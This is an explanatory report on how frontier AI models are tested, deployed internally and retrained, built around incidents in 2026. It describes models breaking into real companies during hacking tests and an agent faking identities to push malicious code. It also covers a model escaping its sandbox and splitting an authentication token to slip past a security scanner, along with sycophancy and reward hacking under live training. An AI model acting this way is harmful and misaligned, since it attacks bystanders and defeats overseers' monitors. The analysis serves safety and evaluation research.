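The Hugging Face disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three real organisations across six of them. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, an outside firm that builds and runs such tests, had supplied the environments.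 Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the credentials it obtained there to get further into that company's systems. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

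The earliest of these incidents took place in April, and Anthropic found all three on 24 July. The two organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic later added a fourth incident, from an exercise by the same partner, and a wider scan found nothing else as severe.

Other developers had also used Irregular. OpenAI learned on 29 July that one of its models had exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Meta announced a similar case on 5 August (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). According to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also changed the company's internal systems.

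Google's case took longest to become public. Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, once by guessing a password and twice with login details from public repositories, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Irregular told the affected developers in late July, and Google confirmed the case in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Google said Gemini stopped each time it realised the company was real, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce the case because its safety checks had worked as intended. Google's assessment is generous, since the model stopped only after it had entered three companies' systems.

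Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosed incidents to a single scenario, which simulated a malicious employee at a medium-sized company. Staff had checked that the company name was fictional but missed a little-known domain. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. But Anthropic describes three different scenarios. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* also reports complaints that the firm didn't disclose the total number of incidents. Adding up the developers' figures would not give that total, because models from different developers may have attacked the same company.

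These breaches went unnoticed partly because a hacking test produces logs full of attacks. A monitor for suspicious behaviour will flag nearly everything, including what the testers asked for, and the one attack on a real company looks much like the thousands on practice machines. Trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before each test would have been a more direct check and takes little effort, but neither Irregular nor its customers did it reliably. By contrast, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

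### A connection opened on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, had deliberately enabled live internet access for its cyber test and switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs (8 per cent), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. No agent broke out of the sandbox.

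The overall rate was 8 per cent, but it varied widely between models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs combined, though by the earlier rule of thumb their true rate could still be up to about 7 per cent. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

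Anthropic's review found break-ins in about 1 run in 23,500, a rate nearly 2,000 times lower than AISI's. The rates aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations, across a wide variety of tests, whereas AISI counted any action outside the test's scope on one difficult challenge. Some of AISI's prompts also contained an error that made the challenge seem impossible to solve by legitimate means. Neither rate measures how often a model would do this for a customer.

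AISI had told the agents which networks they could attack but had set no rules for using the open internet. Clear instructions might have helped, although Anthropic's later review suggests their effect is limited. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) summarises the review, in which Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to behave this way.

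Live access can cause trouble even when the task does not involve hacking. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, had the job of inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, where the tip was marked as spam.

All the cases in this table happened during evaluations:

| Case | Route to the outside | Extent | When it came to light |
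|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tests | Agents exploited an unknown flaw | Hugging Face: code run on 41 production machines | 12 days after agents reached the internet |
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | Connection open by mistake | Three organisations, in 6 of 141,006 runs | About three months after the earliest case |
| Google's tests with Irregular | Connection open by mistake | Three companies | About two months later |
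| Meta's test with Irregular | Connection open by mistake | One company | Announced on 5 August |
| AISI's tests | Connection open on purpose | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | Within three days, then contained in about an hour |

The differences in the second column matter for prevention. Checking the network settings would have prevented the Irregular cases but not AISI's, where the settings were as intended. At OpenAI the settings blocked direct internet access, so preventing that case would have required another barrier behind the one that failed.

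### How often models recognise tests

A contained test can still give misleading results if the model recognises that it is a test. Researchers measure this ability, called evaluation awareness, in two main ways.

One way to measure whether models recognise tests is to show them transcripts and ask which come from tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,000 transcripts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means, roughly, that given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time. Human judges scored 0.92.

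The other is to search a model's written reasoning for remarks that it is probably being tested, which shows how often the idea comes up unprompted. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that the rate of such remarks had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. The study concerned covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. After training meant to reduce these actions, their rate in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the models' reasoning, and rarer when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models suspecting a test.

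By February 2026, models' awareness of being tested had begun to interfere with the tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 says that Apollo found no egregious misalignment in early checkpoints, but the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo doubted its usual tests would provide much evidence. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because designing better experiments would have taken too long.

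A simple formula shows how much awareness can distort a result. Let m be the rate of misbehaviour when a model treats a situation as real, g the rate when it treats it as a test, and r the share of tests that it recognises. Then:

observed rate = (1 − r) × m + r × g

Suppose Lathe secretly skips a required check in 2 per cent of real jobs and never when it recognises a test, so m is 2 per cent and g is zero. If it recognises 20.6 per cent of tests, the testers measure a rate of about 1.6 per cent, which is close enough for most purposes. If it recognises 95 per cent, they measure 0.1 per cent and underestimate the problem 20-fold.

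The figures from written reasoning are probably a lower limit on r, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They can also make the problem look worse than it is, because a model that mentions a test in passing doesn't always behave differently.

### Taking the real world for a test

In a hacking exercise, g can be higher than m, because a model that thinks its target isn't real has little reason to hold back. This happened on real systems in Anthropic's incidents.

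Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned correctly that publishing its package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the calendar showed the year 2026. When automated scanners began installing the package, it treated them as scripted parts of the exercise. Mythos 5 had in effect assumed it was in a sealed test when its actions could reach the real internet.

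Given similar evidence, Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, as Google says Gemini did. Anthropic notes that the research model, which behaved better, was the newest of the three, but warns against drawing conclusions from so few uncontrolled cases.

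In July, Anthropic considered these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had wrong information about its situation. By the end of August, Anthropic was describing them as both, and named motivated reasoning as one of the alignment problems. The later view seems right, because the false statement about internet access explains why Claude began each attack but not why Mythos 5 reasoned its way out of a correct suspicion.

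The same weakness could matter after release. A user who wants help with an attack can claim that the target is a practice machine, and a model that has seen thousands of practice machines in training and testing may readily believe this. Making models better at recognising tests would not reliably fix the problem, because a model that can tell real systems from imitations can also choose to behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. Developers need models that behave well when unsure whether a system is real, for example by treating any system outside their stated scope as real.

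### Safe tests and informative tests

Suppose Lathe's testers seal its environment completely, building a small company with three practice machines and a stored copy of the web. Nothing Lathe does can hurt an outsider, but the company has no customers, nobody answers email, and no web page has anything after a certain date. A capable model could notice any of these.

The testers can remove the clues by connecting Lathe to the live internet, but the test then carries some of the risks of a deployment. Irregular defends limited access by arguing that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it can understate what a model would do for them. This argument is sound but incomplete, because Irregular's own tests also show the risks of that access.

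By the earlier rule of thumb, testers need about 3/q runs to be fairly sure of seeing a behaviour that occurs at a rate of q per run, and in that many runs they should expect about 3/q × q = 3 occurrences. Rarer behaviour needs more runs, but the expected number of occurrences stays at about three. If the behaviour is an attack on a stranger and the connection is live, testing for it this way means letting roughly three attacks happen. Testers can reduce the number to one by stopping the test after the first attack, or to nearly none if a monitor blocks the attack as it starts. AISI had no monitor built to watch the test as it ran, so it could do neither in time.

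How realistic a test needs to be depends on what it measures. Whether Lathe *can* break into a machine has little to do with whether it thinks the machine is real, as long as it tries its hardest. Sealed tests therefore work well for measuring ability, though a model could deliberately underperform or lack a tool it needs to show a skill. Whether Lathe *would* attack a machine without being told to depends heavily on what it believes the machine is. Evaluators can avoid the most dangerous combination, open internet access with filters off, in most ability tests and use other methods to study conduct.

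After the incident, AISI said it would require testers to justify internet access each time, rather than allowing it by default. It is also adding narrower network controls, live monitoring and checks that every task has a legitimate solution. The last check takes little effort and is probably very useful, given how strongly ExploitGym's unsolved problems drew agents to the message board.

### Testing conduct without live systems

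One approach is to put targets outside the scope of the model's task inside the sandbox, as AISI did in a simulation when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

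Without putting anyone at risk, the method caught the kind of behaviour that had reached a real maintainer in July. But a simulated result is hard to interpret, because it can have several explanations that would each call for a different response. Astra may be more willing than Sol to attack bystanders. It may be better at recognising a simulation and see no harm in attacking there. Or it may be more skilled, and complete attacks that Sol would have attempted and failed.

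Another approach is to replay past user sessions. The tester takes a real conversation with an earlier model, removes that model's last answer and has the new model write its own. The new model sees a real request, including any spelling mistakes and odd context, so it has few signs that it is being tested. OpenAI has used such replays, which it calls production evaluations, to look for misbehaviour before release.

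Replays work best for chat, where the test ends with the model's answer. But an agent's actions change what happens next. Suppose the old model opened a file in the recorded session, and Lathe instead asks to query a database. The record contains no answer to that query, so the testers have to invent one, which can again give Lathe clues that it is being tested. They can use another model to simulate the database, but its answers may contain mistakes that a real database wouldn't make.

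A replay also covers only what people asked of older models. Customers who trust Lathe with three hundred servers will give it work that nobody gave its predecessor, and replays can't cover that work until after the first such sessions. Ruling out rare behaviour takes as many replayed sessions as it would ordinary test runs. The sessions also belong to users, so the developer needs permission to use them and has to remove personal details, which can make the text look artificial.

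The remaining approach is to compare the model's internal activity on obvious tests and on ordinary requests, and look for a pattern that tracks the difference. Researchers can then measure that pattern while the model works, even if its written reasoning never mentions a test, or suppress it and see whether the behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, suppressing the internal signs that the model suspected a test made misaligned behaviour more common in some of its tests. This suggests that the model's ordinary results had somewhat overstated how well it behaves.

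It is hard to know when such an intervention has worked. The pattern may track a related idea, such as a sense that a story is fictional, rather than test awareness itself. The model may also represent test awareness in several places, so that turning down one leaves the others active. Turning it down too far can damage the model's reasoning in general, and its behaviour would then be weak evidence of how it acts in use. Outsiders usually can't run the check because it requires access to the weights.

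Even a perfect reading would show only what situation the model thinks it is in. During the package attack, a reading of Mythos 5 would presumably have shown that it thought it was in a test. Only the network logs could have shown the testers that its code was running on 15 real systems.

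## Use inside the developer before release

A developer's own staff often use an unreleased model for real work while testing continues. For weeks or months, it may write the company's software, run its experiments and help build its successor.

### What counts as internal deployment

Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work by its developer's own staff or systems. Somebody relies on the results, whereas in an evaluation testers score them and then discard them. In training, an attempt at a task matters only because its score changes the weights. A release gives people outside the company access to the model.

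*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Apollo Research, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available for access or use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper use nearly the same wording but add that the system must be performing tasks and generating value. A model that staff can access but nobody has used yet would count under Apollo's definition but not under theirs.

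Despite the word "exclusively," both definitions can cover a model that the company also sells, because they concern systems rather than models. Lathe with an administrator password to its maker's servers is a system that no outsider has access to, and it is different from the one that customers use.

Suppose the training software for Lathe 2 keeps crashing, and engineers ask Lathe to find out why. Lathe finds the fault and an engineer adopts the fix. Although the task is about training, this is internal deployment, because the company relies on the fix and Lathe's weights don't change. It becomes training as well if the company records the session, scores it and uses the score to adjust Lathe. Kwon and Casper describe this kind of overlap, in which a model that automates research is doing its job and may also be part of ongoing development and testing. In such cases the safeguards for both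 stages should apply.

Now suppose Lathe, working without tools, writes 50,000 worked examples of bug fixes to train Lathe 2, and people read few of them. This is still internal deployment of Lathe, because the company uses its output, even though the same text is training data for Lathe 2. The classification is less clear if Lathe writes the examples for its own next round of training, since in ordinary RL a model's attempts also become its training data. The purpose of the text settles most of these cases. The company generates rollouts to score them, whereas it uses the examples as a product that it would otherwise have to buy or pay people to write.

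Staff trying out a chatbot before release may be evaluating it or already deploying it internally. An employee who asks it riddles to see where it fails is doing an informal evaluation, while one who has it summarise a contract and acts on the summary is using it as an internal deployment. Kwon and Casper point out that a model can move from experimental use to everyday reliance without any single moment that marks its deployment. A cautious company would therefore treat a model as deployed from the day staff first get access, since it can date that day exactly.

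### What internal use adds

Apollo's report names three features that can set an internal system apart from a public one. The first is weaker safeguards, which may come with wider permissions to use company resources and change code. The second is privileged access, which may extend to the whole company or only to a few teams or executives, and possibly to other AI systems. The third is privileged application, meaning use on work such as the company's own research. Kwon and Casper's comparison also covers, among other things, how the system changes and who would notice a problem.

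| | Sold to customers | Used inside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards** | Refusal training, content filters and usage limits | Fewer, and sometimes a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request |
| **Tools** | Limited permissions through a metered interface | Running code on company systems, starting training runs, directing other AI systems |
| **Changes** | Customers want stable versions | Engineers can retrain, connect or copy the system at any time |
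| **Who notices a problem** | Users, researchers, journalists and competitors | Mostly the company itself, since laws cover internal use only in part |

A company has good reasons to relax safeguards for its staff. It knows who they are and controls the machines they use, and a filter that refuses questions about malware hinders its security staff. But these reasons mainly concern misuse by strangers. They don't make the model more careful, and an agent working for a trustworthy engineer can still delete a database. An employee can also steer an internal system towards harm, deliberately or through a badly written prompt.

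Internal agents need broad access to be useful. An agent that posts results in the company's chat service, updates its project tracker and starts jobs on its servers needs access to all three, and each one adds to what a mistake can affect. Retraining adds to the possible effects over time. If engineers fine-tune Lathe on the company's own code, perhaps after its safety assessment, it gets better at navigating the company's systems. They may also make separate versions for billing, security and research, which then diverge.

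Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect. That month it analysed more than 1 billion decisions and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A separate system goes through transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

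According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, one or two in every 1,000 transcripts are flagged. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which a person sees roughly one in every one or two million. Even if each task produces ten transcripts, Anthropic's agents do far more than the million tasks a month that marked high scale in the comparison of seven cases. That comparison rated a typical internal coding agent medium. Anthropic's internal use looks small only in the number of people with access.

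According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers an instance of unrestricted agents that had access to sensitive resources and no monitoring.

Apollo's report focuses on two dangers. One is loss of control, for example if an agent alters the software that will train its successors. The other is that a small group gains power through abilities that nobody outside the company has, which could happen even if the model did exactly what it was told. Apollo offered both as hypothetical illustrations.

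### How long the stage lasts

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, 42 days later. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives a matching figure of at least six weeks. They write that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release.

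The period when only Anthropic had the model probably ended before the 7 April announcement, because giving launch partners access was already a release. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, an online critique of the company, uses Anthropic's own documents to argue that these partners had access well before that date.

Anthropic carried out a new 24-hour alignment review of the model before using it more widely as an agent inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic admitted the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. Anthropic also acknowledged that long runs with network access were hard to test in a short time. A 24-hour review has to rely on shorter tasks because it cannot cover a run that lasts several days.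 Anthropic's system card for the model lists reports from pilot use among the main evidence about its behaviour, so the staff's daily work was in effect part of the testing.

Some models are never released. Mowshowitz describes two unreleased models from Anthropic's August report. One is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic doesn't expect to use it widely even inside the company. The other is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic intends it for internal use only. For such a model, the expected harm after release (A) is zero, so even a release gate with excellent tests prevents none of the total harm.

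### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, is the fullest public account of problems at this stage. It concerns a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

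OpenAI began with limited, monitored use of the model inside the company. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying. One of its tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the result only in Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions ask entrants to submit to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a hole in the sandbox and then submitting its work publicly.

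OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cite it. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company, Prime Intellect, was testing on the same public contest. An unreleased OpenAI model had thus influenced a rival's model, and outsiders had relied on the result of a run that OpenAI calls an internal evaluation.

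The case also shows how a short test can mislead. If OpenAI had stopped the run after half an hour, it would have seen a model that stayed in its sandbox.

In another case, the model was working on a problem and noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions. It tried to retrieve them from the software that scored submissions. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole string. It told the user, and stated in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

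Checking actions one at a time works badly when a model splits a blocked action into steps, because each step can look acceptable. Writing a piece of text to a file and joining two pieces of text are each harmless, and only the whole sequence shows that the model is rebuilding a password that a scanner had just stopped it from using.

After these and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal access. It wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, where its models had done worse. It also built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also gave users better tools for seeing what the model had done.

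OpenAI then replayed a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model logged into other running machines without a good reason and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop. OpenAI's rating seems generous here, since the command did no damage only because it timed out.

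The replay was also a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards after studying incidents of this kind. A fairer test would use situations the designers had never seen. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. On the day it published this account, it also traced the Hugging Face break-in to agents in its own cyber evaluations. So even if the safeguards worked for the long-running model, other agents at the company were still escaping.

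OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers should combine testing with limited, monitored deployment. This is reasonable, but the evidence more directly shows that OpenAI's existing tests did not suit a model that works for this long. Longer tests might have caught some of the problems earlier, and the speedrun case came from an evaluation. When developers learn from use, they discover each problem only after the model has done something unwanted on a real system.

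### How internal use feeds back into training

OpenAI used what it learned from its staff's sessions to retrain the model. Internal models can also shape training more directly by doing some of the work.

- **Training code:** Lathe repairs the software that trains Lathe 2 but introduces a bug that counts a test as passed when the test fails to run. The training then rewards attempts that break the tests.
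- **Training data:** Lathe's 50,000 examples include its habit of skipping slow checks, and Lathe 2 learns the habit from them.
- **Grading:** Lathe scores Lathe 2's attempts and gives high marks to fixes that skip the same checks.

How far a bad habit spreads depends on how much of it each model passes to the next. Let bₙ be the share of jobs in which model n skips a required check. Suppose that the next model inherits a fraction a of this rate, and that other causes add a constant e:

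bₙ₊₁ = a × bₙ + e

If a is below 1, the rate settles at e / (1 − a). For a hypothetical e of 1 per cent, that is 2 per cent when a is 0.5 and 10 per cent when a is 0.9. If a is 1 or more, the rate keeps rising with each model until something stops it. People who check the code, data and scores lower a by removing some errors before they reach the next model. A test at release can still catch the habit, but only if testers know to look for it.

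All of this can happen without bad intentions, but Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview also considers deliberate versions, in which a model poisons the training data of future models or hides backdoors in code to help those models if they are misaligned.

Companies are trying to measure how much of their research AI now does. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher, according to *Research acceleration* (2026). Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leads" corresponds to AL4 on a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close human direction. More than 90 per cent of Anthropic's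 work was at AL3 or above, including at least 64 per cent at AL3. Anthropic found no area at AL5.

Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages. It acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks. The records are still probably better evidence than the staff survey it cited in its February risk report. METR (2026) reviewed that report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

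AI systems reproduced about 20 per cent of the published research in one benchmark in 2024 and nearly all of it fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that such scores may not reflect how much companies actually automate their R&D. They propose also tracking whether oversight keeps up with faster research.

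The share of work that AI leads also doesn't show how much faster the company develops new models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the remaining parts allow:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

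p is the share of the original time spent on the part that was sped up, and s is how many times faster that part has become. If writing code took 40 per cent of a project's time and AI makes it 10 times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.6 times faster.

METR's later study, which drew on Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews, found that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the study's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the research.

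Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted much of the report, including the analysis of what might slow the process down. McCandlish said that publishing the details could help other companies go faster. That is a fair concern, but the redactions leave the public dependent on what companies choose to share. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies this problem across the field.

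If human review limits the pace of research, a company under pressure to move faster can let one model check another's code. This might work well if the two models make different mistakes, but if they make similar ones, the reviewing model will tend to miss the other's errors, and more of them will pass into the next model.

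## Models that keep learning after release

Customers, like a developer's own staff, can change a model's successor by using the model. They press thumbs-up buttons, accept or delete suggested code and complain about wrong answers, and the developer can turn any of this into training data. How badly this undermines a release test depends mostly on how fast the feedback reaches the weights that customers use. Some developers retrain every few months. Cursor, the code-editor company, has cut the cycle to a few hours, and in some research systems the weights change while the model is working.

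### Retraining every few months

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a slow form of learning after release, through periodic updates. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. Each involved new post-training. Engineers tested many small adjustments separately, combined the promising ones in a single model and evaluated the result.

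The update of 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal for RL based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

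An invented example shows how a fairly small weight on user ratings can change which answer training favours. Suppose someone asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 10 per cent of the reward, the frank answer gets 0.76 overall and the flattering one 0.63. At 30 per cent, the flattering answer gets 0.69 and the frank one 0.68, so training starts to favour flattery.

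Before launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for deployment tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

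The A/B test was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If people like being flattered, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and then do well in a test that also uses their ratings. The testers who had doubts were the only independent check.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it proactively. As a result, many users could have noticed a change in the model before they knew about the update.

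The GPT-4o case is a better warning about tests that don't cover the relevant behaviour, although it is sometimes used as a warning about models that learn from users. This is because OpenAI had a fixed checkpoint, time to examine it and an older version to go back to. Faster learning leaves less time to examine a model.

### Cursor's online learning

Online learning means frequently updating a model's weights using its interactions with current users. Cursor first applied it to Tab, the feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a great deal of data about which suggestions people accept.

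A simplified version of the reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent, so the model learns to make no suggestion when the chance is lower. The trained model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

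Each update must be calculated from data produced by the model being updated, so whenever the weights change, Cursor gives the new checkpoint to users to collect fresh data. In 2025, collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours per step, enough time for 25 to 33 million requests at Tab's average rate.

Cursor now does something similar with Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

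1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to customers and records how they respond to its work.
2. Its software collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these interactions and turns the responses into reward signals.
3. The training software works out how to adjust all the weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
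5. If the results are good, customers get the new checkpoint, and their use of it supplies the data for the next cycle.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and latency (the wait for a response) fell by 10.3 per cent. These gains are modest but useful for a product in daily use. These metrics do not measure whether Composer's code became more or less secure, or whether the agent became more likely to take risky actions.

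Cursor trains on real customer sessions because of the train-test mismatch it tried to reduce in Composer 2's training environments. It can imitate a customer's computer quite well, but not the customer. Training on real sessions removes that problem, though the trial and error of RL then happens on customers' own code instead of in a sandbox. The customer is watching and can reject an edit, but this safeguard is weaker when an agent works alone for hours.

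### Reward hacking in production

Jackson and colleagues found two cases in which Composer learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. In one, Cursor had been discarding any example that contained an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because training penalized only the failures that stayed in the data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

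The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and code it didn't write couldn't lower the score. Composer therefore started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often appropriate, but the reward never penalized asking too often, and the editing rate would have dropped sharply without a correction. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

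Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also easier to catch, because customers who need working software complain, whereas a benchmark just records a higher score. This is convincing for behaviour that annoys customers, but it doesn't cover behaviour they like, as with GPT-4o's flattery, or harm they can't see. If Lathe learned to skip slow security checks, customers would probably like the speed, and the reward would rise until somebody was hacked.

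Companies can also use online learning without having trained their own frontier model. Cursor built Composer 2.5, like Composer 2, on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. A start-up called Trajectory sells the method as a service. According to Inc. Russia, its customers connect an open model to their applications, collect data on how well it works and have the platform retrain it automatically. These customers include Harvey, which makes software for lawyers. Any tests the original developer ran predate these companies' changes to the model.

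### A test of a moving model

A thorough assessment can take two weeks. If evaluators began one on a Composer checkpoint and Cursor kept up its fastest pace of one checkpoint every five hours, the number of newer checkpoints by the time they finished would be:

14 × 24 / 5 ≈ 67

At Tab's pace, the figure would be 168 to 224. If the model were retrained every ten weeks, the evaluators would most likely finish before the next version came out.

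The total effect of 67 small updates depends on whether they push in the same direction. Suppose Lathe refuses 95 per cent of dangerous requests, and each update moves this rate by 0.1 percentage points. If the direction is random, the changes mostly cancel out, and the typical total is about 0.8 points (0.1 × √67). If something in the reward consistently favours complying, the total is 6.7 points. Lathe would then refuse about 88 per cent of dangerous requests and comply with more than twice as many as the evaluators' checkpoint did.

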